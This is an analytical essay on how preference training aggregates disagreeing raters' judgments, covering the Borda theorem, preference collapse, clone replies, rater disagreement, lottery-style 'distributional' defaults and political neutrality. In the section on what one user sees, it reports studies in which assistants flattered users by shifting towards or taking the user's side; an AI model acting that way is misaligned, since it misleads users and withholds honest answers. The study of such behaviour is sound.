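A developer who bases an assistant's defaults on surveys has to choose a rule for combining people's answers and accept its faults. Developers who train on human preferences also use such a rule, even if they never considered copying the public, because the training turns many raters' judgments into one score for each reply. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes producing one score from raters who disagree as "an act of aggregation".

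Researchers more often describe the training as estimation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods assume one true scale of quality, which raters report with random errors. If 60 raters prefer one reply and 40 prefer the other, the method treats the split as random error in judging a shared standard. That is sensible when the replies give different boiling points for water, but when they disagree about whether it is acceptable to eat meat, the 40 may have made no error. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that real datasets pool anonymous raters whose tastes, values and expertise differ widely.

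In preference training, unlike in an opinion survey, people judge how an assistant should reply. But how their judgments combine isn't obvious from the training procedure.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its main steps:

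1. A rater reads a prompt and two replies, and picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply a number called its reward. Replies that raters tend to pick should get higher rewards.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

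The second step needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Most developers use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards imply that raters will split evenly. A reward for A that is 0.41 higher than B's implies a 60% chance that a rater picks A, and one that is 2.2 higher implies 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

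The formula gives A the same lead of 0.41 in two very different situations. In one, every rater leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B.

Some of the feedback now comes from AI. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares replies using a written list of principles, and the developer trains the reward model on those comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine their contributions.

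### The Borda theorem

The Bradley-Terry formula combines raters' judgments in nearly the same way as the Borda rule, a points-based voting method. For a given prompt, a reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. According to the theorem, if training has unlimited comparisons and can give each reply any reward, the rewards rank replies in the same order as their Borda scores.

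Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the rewards predict the raters' choices. At the minimum, a tiny change to one reply's reward makes no difference to the loss.
2. For a reply y, this condition holds only if two averages are equal. One is the share of comparisons against random rivals that y actually wins, which is its Borda score. The other is the share that the rewards predict it will win.
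3. The predicted share rises whenever y's reward rises, because a higher reward improves y's predicted chances against every rival. A reply with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in 1929 to score tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for preference training.

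Real reward models only approximate this ideal. A single network scores every reply to every prompt, so changing its reward for one reply also changes its rewards for others. Halpern and colleagues describe how a simplified reward model, which scores each reply as a weighted sum of fixed features, can give one reply a lower reward than another even when every rater prefers the first. Training has to fit all the comparisons with one set of learned weights, so it may get a unanimous pair wrong to fit many others. Later work found the same failure in more complex models.

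*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that neural networks trained to predict election winners often behave like the Borda rule, even when the elections in the training data used a different rule.

### How a majority's first choice can lose

Suppose an assistant has three possible replies to a question about immigration: (A) admit more people, (B) keep the present number and (C) admit fewer. Suppose also that 55% of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table covers the case where raters compare each pair of replies equally often.

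| Reply | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: admit more | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B: keep the present number | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C: admit fewer | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A majority ranks option A first, so A would win a direct vote against either of the others. A is also the median answer, because the person in the middle of the range from "more" to "fewer" wants more. A majority default and a median-person default would both give A, but preference training gives the highest reward to B.

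If A's reward is set to 0, solving gives B a reward of 0.53 and C a reward of −0.99. These rewards imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when everybody does. The two errors cancel in B's average win rate, which is 72.5% under both the predicted and the actual preferences, and the theorem requires only the averages to match.

B wins only because the developer also showed raters C, a reply that no one ranks first. Without C, A would have won by 55% to 45%. In general, if a share m of raters hold the majority's ranking in this example, A's Borda score is m and B's is 1 − m/2, so A wins only if m is more than two-thirds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people in which red wins, although three of them rank blue first and red second and only two rank red first and blue last.

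The Borda rule and pairwise majorities sometimes agree. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the reply with the highest reward also beats every other reply in a direct vote. Conflicts arise when people's preferences don't fit the formula, and there is no particular reason to expect preferences that depend on values to fit it.

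Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda rule can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the immigration example, the 55% could claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score would fall to 0.45, and A would win with 0.55. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback trains a model might.

### Compromise and blandness

The Borda rule tends to favour replies that many people find acceptable. Suppose raters fall into three equal groups on eating meat. One thinks it is wrong, another thinks it is fine, and the third thinks it is fine only if the animals lived well. Each group ranks the reply that states its own view first and a hedge such as "it depends on your values" second. Its members split evenly on how to rank any two of the remaining replies.

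Two-thirds of raters prefer the hedge to any given rival, so its Borda score is 0.67. Each of the other three replies loses to the hedge among two-thirds of raters and ties with the remaining two replies, so its score is 0.44. Preference training therefore gives the highest reward to a reply that is nobody's first choice.

This result has a good defence, since the hedge would also beat each of the other replies two to one in a direct vote, so choosing it doesn't override a majority. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no group strongly objects to. An assistant that talks to people from all three camps might do well to prefer such a reply. When Stray and colleagues tested balanced replies with Americans, the replies got similar approval from both sides.

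Critics usually say the rule rewards blandness, because a distinctive reply that some people love and others hate can lose to one that everybody finds tolerable. The hedge in the example gives the user almost no information, but a careful account of all three positions might also have come second in everyone's ranking. Comparisons alone don't show whether raters liked a compromise because it was fair or because it avoided the question, and a vague compromise will win if the developer offers raters no other kind.

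Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is a small nuisance to 80% of customers, with a value of −1 to each, and has a value of 10 to each of the other 20%. The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm, even though 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

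The paper doesn't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more, since it could be dangerous for an AI to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. The data also can't show how strongly people feel, because votes will split 50/50 whether everyone is indifferent between two replies or half the population passionately supports each one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons can be enough to tell these populations apart. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead uses the time people take to choose, and shows that this can recover the population's average preference in a simplified model.

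Despite these problems, preference training may still serve people fairly well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares it with the best possible model, judged by average usefulness to users with diverse preferences. The trained model is nearly as useful as the best possible one if the replies that raters compare resemble what the model produced before RLHF. Otherwise, some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These results concern average usefulness, which is a different goal from representing what people think.

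### How optimisation removes the spread

The rewards still contain some information about disagreement. A lead of 0.41 implies that 40% of raters would pick the other reply. Much of this information can disappear in the last step, when the developer trains the language model to seek high rewards. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of that step as

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

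The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is the strength of optimisation. A higher β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the starting model gives each reply equally often. After training, the odds that the model gives A rather than B are 1.5 to the power β. The table shows the results for several values of β, along with those for a 51/49 preference and for the hedge about eating meat.

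| Strength (β) | Output when raters split 60/40 | Output when raters split 51/49 | How often the model gives the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 51/49 | 40% |
| 5 | 88/12 | 55/45 | 91% |
| 10 | 98/2 | 60/40 | 99.7% |
| No penalty | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100% |

In the bottom row, the model gives the reply that a 51% majority prefers in every conversation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". Several studies that Halpern and colleagues cite have found that training narrows the range of real models' replies.

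At a strength of 1, the model's output matches how people split between two replies, as a distributional default would, but it doesn't match how they split among the three camps. A distributional default would state each camp's view a third of the time and never give the hedge, since the hedge is nobody's first choice. Preference training at a strength of 1 gives the hedge 40% of the time and each camp's view 20% of the time, because it reproduces how often replies win comparisons rather than how many people hold each view.

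The result also depends on the starting model. If 60% of raters prefer A and the training strength is 1, a model that gave A 10% of the time before training will give it 14% of the time afterward, and one that gave it 90% of the time will give it 93% of the time. The text the model learned from before this training therefore still influences its answers.

Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of replies from two small starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the model usually gave one reply a much higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the cause, since a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the reply gets longer. The finding is hard to apply to opinions because a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, and one wording can be very improbable even if the opinion is common.

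Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the ideal model's output probabilities match the reward model's. It reduced their measure of the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Even a perfect match would copy the reward model rather than the public, so the hedge would still appear in 40% of replies.

### Majority-vote labels

When several raters compare the same pair of replies, many developers keep only the majority's choice for training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the aggregation rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

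In the immigration example, A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none. The Copeland rule therefore ranks A first, while the Borda rule ranks B first. The raters' opinions are the same under both rules, so the assistant's answer depends on a step that many engineers would consider data cleaning. The hedge about meat wins under either rule because it beats every other reply directly.

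Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. Borda picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, picks A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, picks B.

The Copeland rule follows majority preferences better than the Borda rule does, but it ignores the size of each majority. A 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label, and the minority's choices disappear before training begins. The reward model then learns from data in which the raters seem unanimous. This pushes the rewards further apart, which makes the output even less varied after the last step of training.

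Earlier work found that RLHF violates almost all the basic requirements of voting theory. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that it still respects pairwise majorities under plausible assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one of these assumptions is that a single person labels each comparison. The "majority" for each pair of replies is then one person's choice, so the result seems to show that training follows the labels it receives, but it is less clear that those labels reflect what most people would choose.

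### Near-duplicate replies

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but in preference training the candidates are usually replies that a language model wrote. Models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Under the Borda rule, the number of versions of each answer can affect which answer wins.

The immigration example also works with only two opinions. Suppose reply A says to admit more people, B says to admit fewer, and C is a clumsier version of B. The 55% who want more rank the replies A, B, C, and the 45% who want fewer rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are the same as before, so B wins. A would have won if the model had not phrased the minority's opinion twice.

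Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call nearly identical replies approximate clones. A training method is robust to them if, when a near-copy of an existing reply is added, it gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the rewards of the others. They prove that the standard method isn't robust in this sense.

The researchers also ran a test with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. When the researchers trained a reward model on the original descriptions, those about romance got the highest average reward. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art got the highest average reward instead.

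Their solution is to give less weight to replies that resemble others. If replies were points on a map, each one's weight would be the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other reply, so two near-copies would split roughly the area that one would have alone. With these weights, the average rewards for food, art and romance hardly changed when the researchers added the copies.

The test shows that clones can change the result, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions of Paris may not separate so neatly into topics, and the raters were simulated. The solution also requires someone to decide which replies count as similar, which can be a value judgment on contested questions. A system that measures similarity by wording might treat "abortion should be legal in most cases" and "abortion should be illegal in most cases"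 as near-copies, although they express opposite views.

### When the raters disagree

All these effects depend on raters disagreeing, and they often do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies, mostly to real users' requests. Preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The study didn't count pairs on which the raters had only slight preferences. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

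The researchers classified the reasons for disagreement in a sample of 50 disputed pairs from each dataset. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, unclear prompts and matters of taste were also common. Errors in the replies were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in what people wanted rather than careless rating, which undermines the idea that raters are all applying one shared standard. Few of these disputes were about politics or morality, though some concerned whether the assistant should refuse a request, so the study can't show how raters divide on abortion or eating meat.

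Reward models largely missed the disagreement. For HelpSteer2, the researchers trained one to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. When raters agreed on the better reply, its scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. The difference was 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's judgment instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. When the researchers used the score gap from the standard reward models to identify disputed pairs, the results were slightly worse than guessing.

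Tests of finished models can have the same fault. Many developers use a language model to judge which of two replies is better. On the MultiPref dataset, such a judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. An assistant that responds cautiously where people disagree may therefore score lower.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each reply, where a wide range indicates that people would disagree about it. The versions they tested were about as accurate as standard models at predicting which reply raters preferred. At spotting disputed pairs of replies, they scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they would still miss many disputes.

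Siththaranjan and colleagues had already tried a similar method on disagreement caused by the instructions to raters. For half of an Anthropic dataset, raters had picked the more helpful reply, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. They then trained a model that predicted a range of rewards for each reply, and used the bottom of the range as the score. This cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

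The method works because it penalises replies that score well by one standard and badly by another. On a contested question, it would penalise any reply that some people strongly dislike, so it would favour hedged replies even more than the Borda rule does.

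## Giving different users different answers in proportion to opinion

Preference training tends to push an assistant towards one reply, even when many people disagree with it. A distributional default keeps the disagreement by giving each answer as often as people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues list mostly research uses for such a model, including simulating a population, testing a questionnaire before real people see it, and studying the internet as a record of culture. A model that is excellent at simulating surveys can still be a bad adviser, because a researcher collects thousands of answers and looks at the spread, while someone who asks an assistant whether eating meat is wrong gets one answer and may act on it.

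### What one user sees

In the meat example, an assistant with this default would answer 9 to some users and 1 to others, and neither reply would mention the other. Only the developer, who can read every conversation, would see the spread of public opinion.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that disagreement should be visible within a conversation, because that is where people encounter it. They point out that an assistant could reproduce the spread of public opinion by flattery alone. If 60% of users would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, an assistant that agrees with whoever is asking will say yes in 60% of conversations and no in 40%. This matches the users' opinions exactly, but none of them hears a view they didn't already hold. OpenAI's GPT behaved much like this in Timoneda's test, taking the user's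 side on abortion whichever side that was.

A lottery differs from flattery because it ignores what the user thinks. In the same example, 48% of users would hear the opposite of their own opinion (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and some of them would argue back. Vishwarupe and colleagues think an assistant should change its position only when someone gives it a good reason. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models shifted towards the user's opinion and scored poorly on whether the shift had a principled basis. An assistant that picks its opinion by lot would struggle to do better, because it has only a random number to justify holding firm, and giving way would make it a flatterer.

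### The case for drawing lots

The main attraction is that each view appears in proportion to its support. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and answers from different countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so an assistant that gave only the most popular answer would leave out the opinions of at least 40% of respondents in those cases.

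An AI that picks each user's answer at random, in proportion to how many people hold each opinion, doesn't give everyone the same answer. If the majority is wrong, only some users get its wrong answer, whereas a majority default would give it to everyone. If the proportions match the opinions of the AI's own users, this method also avoids the feedback loop in which a majority default enlarges the majority.

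Political theorists have proposed a similar rule for elections. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) defends "lottery voting", in which people vote for their favourite option and one randomly chosen ballot decides the outcome, so an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. The name comes from Amar (1984), who wanted to elect legislators this way. Amar thought the method would help scattered political minorities, such as libertarians and socialists, who win few or no seats in ordinary elections.

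Saunders takes political equality to mean that everyone has the same chance of influencing the group's decision. Majority rule can fail this test, because if the same five members of a group of nine always vote together, the other four never affect anything. Saunders also imagines a society in which three-quarters of people are "economizers", who want the cheapest option, and one-quarter are "aesthetes", who will pay for clean air and trees. If the society makes four such decisions by majority rule, the economizers win all four. If it tosses a coin each time, the aesthetes can expect to win two, which is more than their share of the population justifies. If it draws one ballot at random each time, they win one on average.

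This fairness means that people get their way less often in total. Suppose eight people make eight decisions and split five to three in the same way each time. Under majority rule, people get their way 40 times, but they are always the same five people. If each side wins in proportion to its numbers, the total falls to 34, but all eight people get their way at least three times.

Saunders favors a lottery only when a lasting minority would otherwise always lose, the dispute is about conflicting interests rather than facts, and none of the options is terrible. It suits low-stakes decisions among people who trust each other, such as friends choosing a restaurant. Where majorities shift from one issue to the next, Saunders would usually keep majority rule, because everyone can expect to win more often than not.

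Lottery voting is attractive because it gives lasting minorities a chance to win, and some of an assistant's users belong to such minorities. Only 4% of US adults call eating meat morally wrong, so an assistant that copied the most common American answer would never say so, while one that drew lots would say so to one user in 25. But users, unlike voters, don't need a common decision, so describing their view alongside the others in one reply is a simpler way to include them. Voters also know that a lottery decided the result, while a user who receives a confident opinion can't tell that it was chosen at random.

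### Why nobody gains by misreporting

A lottery can also remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies rules that use people's rankings to set each option's chance of winning. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking. One strategy-proof rule is to draw one ballot at random and choose the option it ranks first. A ballot makes a difference only if it is drawn, and in that case an honest ballot gets the voter their favourite. Another strategy-proof rule is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

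Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a mixture of rules that let a single voter's ballot decide and rules that limit the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are three or more options and the rule must never pick one that everybody ranks below some other option, the only rules left are lotteries over dictators, in which chance picks a person and that person's favourite wins. Economists call the lottery a random dictatorship when everyone has an equal chance, and a distributional default applies it afresh to each conversation.

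For an assistant, this means that a campaign group couldn't shift the answers by getting its members to exaggerate in the survey, as it could if the developer averaged the responses. It would have to persuade more people. However, Gibbard's guarantee applies to ballots without ties, and many survey respondents are indifferent about something. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that once people may be indifferent between options, no extension of the lottery is both strategy-proof and efficient.

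Gibbard introduced the lottery as an "unattractive" example, and regarded the theorem as showing how much a group must give up to prevent strategic voting. The lottery is unattractive partly because it can pass over a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose two equal camps each value their own favourite at 10, the other camp's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 8. The lottery never picks the compromise, because nobody ranks it first, so each person can expect a value of 5 instead of 8. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, only a rule with one fixed dictator both prevents strategic voting and always avoids this kind of waste. An assistant that divides its answers in proportion to opinion may be wasteful in the same way, since the Americans whom Stray and colleagues surveyed liked balanced replies almost as much as replies that took their own side.

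### Where the lottery gives bad advice

One survey of American adults suggests that 80% think the earth is round, 10% think it is flat and 10% aren't sure. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) ask what a model should say about the shape of the earth if opinion is divided this way. An assistant that samples from these opinions tells one user in ten, with full confidence, that the earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer an assistant that always replies that most people believe the earth is round, that scientific evidence supports them, and that a noticeable minority believes it is flat.

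A supporter of the distributional default could answer that the shape of the earth isn't a contested question, so the default doesn't apply. That deals with one of Wagner and Abend's objections, that the number of people who believe something is not evidence for it. Their other objection is that each reply gives only one position, so sampling hides from the user the variety it is meant to represent. This objection remains even if every opinion is legitimate.

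Someone who asks the same question on two days may get opposite advice. In the meat example, the two answers would differ 61.5% of the time, and in 36% of cases one would be 1 and the other 9. A user who wanted permission to eat meat could keep asking. Each attempt has a 45% chance of producing a 9, so three attempts would produce at least one 83% of the time. Saunders foresaw the same problem in politics, where a losing group might immediately reintroduce its proposal in the hope of better luck, and suggested protecting each decision for a set period. A developer could store each user's draw, but the user would then get the same randomly chosen person's opinion for months without knowing why.

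An assistant that answers in proportion to opinion would express harmful views as often as people hold them. About 30% of the world's adults think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, so about three in ten parents who asked would be told this, while a majority default would tell none of them. The majority default does worse when the harmful view is the popular one. If the assistant copied world opinion on homosexuality, a majority default would condemn it in every conversation, and a proportional default in about six out of ten. But the proportional default takes no account of who is asking, so a gay teenager would be as likely as anyone else to hear the condemnation.

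Some AI systems also take actions, and an action can't always reflect the spread of opinion. An assistant ordering a hundred lunches can divide them between meat and vegan meals, but one that discovers its user's employer is evading tax either reports the employer or doesn't. If 30% of the public would report it, choosing at random in proportion to opinion gives the assistant a 30% chance of doing something it can't undo.

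Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, consider this problem for self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people around the world chose who should survive in imaginary crashes. Other researchers had proposed describing each person's choices by a list of weights and averaging the lists. Feffer and colleagues modelled a population with a majority and a minority group, and found that averaging gives the minority less than its share of the disputed cases. If both groups misreport their weights strategically, the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome.

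Random dictatorship fixes both faults, since a minority of 20% wins 20% of the time and nobody gains by misreporting. Feffer and colleagues still hesitate to recommend it. They cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", and note that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than a random stranger's. The developer would also have to choose whether to draw once for the whole fleet or again for each crash. Drawing once would impose one stranger's ethics on every road user, while drawing each time would follow each view in proportion to its support, but nobody could predict what a car would do.

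### Why matching each question is not enough

An assistant can match public opinion on every question and still express sets of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose half the public thinks that eating meat, wearing leather, keeping animals in zoos, hunting and testing medicines on animals are all acceptable, and the other half thinks all five are wrong. If the assistant picks each answer separately, at random in proportion to public opinion, it will call each practice acceptable in about half of conversations. But a user who asks about all five could get any of 32 combinations of answers, only two of which anyone holds.

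| The assistant's five answers | Number of combinations | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All from one camp | 2 | 6% |
| Four from one camp, one from the other | 10 | 31% |
| Three from one camp, two from the other | 20 | 63% |

In most conversations, then, the assistant expresses a combination of views that nobody in this public holds, such as condemning leather and zoos while approving of meat, hunting and animal testing. A test that compared the assistant's share of each answer with the public's, one question at a time, would find no error. Real camps are less uniform, so some of the mixed combinations would have supporters, but this test wouldn't show how many.

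A model can also match the overall spread of opinion on a question while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures still chooses A half the time overall, as the population does. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. If a developer used such a model to give users the spread of opinion in their own group, people in both groups would usually hear the view that most of their group rejects.

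### Repairs and what they cost

The table lists five possible repairs and the problems each one solves. None of them determines what an agent should do when it must take a single action.

| Repair | Flat-earth replies | Opposite advice on two days | Harmful views | Sets of views nobody holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unreasonable answers, then draw | Solved if the filter catches them | Not solved | Depends on the filter | Not solved |
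| Draw one person and use all their views | Not solved | Solved if the assistant keeps the same person | Not solved | Solved |
| Draw lots only on questions of value | Solved | Not solved | Mostly not solved | Not solved |
| State how opinion is divided | Solved | Solved | The assistant reports them without endorsing them | Solved |
| Set out all the reasonable views | Solved | Solved | Depends on what counts as reasonable | Solved |

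A filter needs someone to decide what is reasonable. Saunders suggests two kinds of filter for lottery voting: courts that strike down options violating rights, and a rule that an option must have the support of at least 10% of voters. The second avoids judging the content of an opinion, but the flat-earth view, at 10%, would just qualify. A threshold also means that the method is no longer strategy-proof, because people can gain by misreporting their opinions. Suppose 9% of people favour A, 41% favour B and 50% favour C, and A's supporters prefer B to C. If they answer honestly, the filter removes A, and B's chance is 41 out of 91, or 45%. If they claim to favour B, its chance rises to 50%.

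Sampling a whole person's views requires surveys in which the same people answer many questions, and the developer has to keep each person's answers. A language model would have to guess the person's opinions on anything the surveys didn't ask about. The user also gets that person's prejudices and contradictions. In the example of the two camps, though, this method fully solves the problem, because every conversation expresses a set of views that half the public holds.

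Using the lottery only for questions of value follows Saunders, who excludes factual disputes, such as how tall Everest is or whether one person shot another, but admits that the line is blurred. Capital punishment raises questions of justice and mercy, but also of whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people. An assistant could answer the factual questions from the evidence and use the lottery only for how much mercy should count. It would then need to separate facts from values in every reply, though few people's opinions divide so neatly.

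An assistant can also report opinion instead of voicing it. "About 60% of people say yes" is a checkable claim about the public that doesn't take a side. Wagner and Abend explain the difference with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone guessing the next toss does best by always saying heads. Those guesses don't show how biased the coin is, but the person can state the bias. In the same way, an assistant can state the division of opinion in one reply instead of spreading it over thousands of conversations that no user will compare.

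Where good surveys exist, reporting the split in opinion seems the best replacement for giving different users different answers, but the assistant has to get the figures right. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often unreliable, though they are better than those inferred from how likely the model is to produce each answer. The developer must also say whose opinion the figures describe. And a percentage doesn't help much if the user wants reasons. An assistant that always reported the split would also fail the formal test of distributional pluralism, because it would give everyone the same reply.

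An Overton-style overview gives the reasons behind different views. But Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that such replies can overload readers, include irrelevant material for the sake of coverage, and create false balance.

The lottery still has a modest use when someone wants a single pick and little depends on it. If thousands of people in one city ask where to eat tonight, an assistant that always names the most popular restaurant will fill it and send nobody to the others. Choosing at random in proportion to popularity spreads people out, and the assistant can tell them it chose that way.

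### Which kind of neutrality this is

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI can be completely neutral in politics, because a moderate view is still a political position and staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. They describe eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Some apply to a single reply, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems that people use. The table compares the distributional default with each of the eight.

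| Level | Approximation | What it means | Does the distributional default fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refusal | The system declines to answer | No |
| Reply | Avoidance | It says something related without answering | No |
| Reply | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | No, it gives one view |
| Reply | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the reply as biased | Only if the reply mentions the draw |
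| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats users alike, whoever they are | Partly: the odds are the same, but the answers differ |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own views | No |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | Only if the developer publishes the shares |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist | Closest, but within one system |

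The distributional default most resembles neutrality through diversity, which Fisher and colleagues base on the idea of a marketplace of ideas. A country's newspapers may each be partisan, but readers can compare them. An assistant that follows the distributional default is like a newsstand that gives each reader one newspaper at random with the name removed. Fisher and colleagues credit diversity with giving people control over which source they use, and say that it depends on people knowing each system's bias. Users who are given answers at random without being told have neither that control nor that knowledge.

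The default also resembles uniform neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues express as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L): the system M should respond to question x in about the same way whether the information about the user is K or L. A distributional default satisfies this in its probabilities, since a conservative and a liberal have the same chance of hearing each view. But users value uniform treatment partly for its consistency, which two people comparing their replies would not find. Fisher and colleagues say neutrality is out of reach partly because a model can be neutral on average but biased in particular replies, and a distributional default does this by design.

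Fisher and colleagues also tested how models respond to 150 political opinion questions, each in 20 wordings. GPT-4o sorted the replies, and its labels agreed with those of human checkers 75% of the time, so the figures are approximate. GPT-4o's own replies gave an overview of reasonable views 99.3% of the time. The researchers labelled a reply "Bias" if it took a side without acknowledging it, as about 21% of replies from DeepSeek's R1 and about 8% from Llama 3.3 did. If a model by default picked each answer at random in proportion to public opinion, its replies would get the same label whenever they stated an opinion without mentioning the random choice, even if the replies as a whole closely matched the public's views.

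Labelling the reply would only partly help, because Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) recommend that developers use conflicting measures of neutrality together, since each captures something that some people mean by the word. A developer using this default would need to check both the spread of answers across all conversations and what each reply tells its reader.

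## How closely models match public opinion

A developer who wants an assistant to copy the public, or to report what the public thinks, has to check whether it does so accurately. Researchers usually ask a model a survey question, find the probability it gives each answer, and compare that with the share of people who chose the answer. The closeness of the two is called the distributional match.

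Researchers can find the probabilities by reading off how likely the model is to produce the letter A, B, C or D as its next token, by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. The same model can match the public well by one method and badly by another.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose a survey asks how often eating meat is acceptable. The table shows invented answers from the public and four models, along with three measures of how far each model's answers are from the public's.

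| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Always | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | – | – | – |
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Model D | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two rows to agree. It is 30% for both Model A and Model B, but Model A's errors are much milder. Model A answers "sometimes" where people answer "always", while Model B answers "never".

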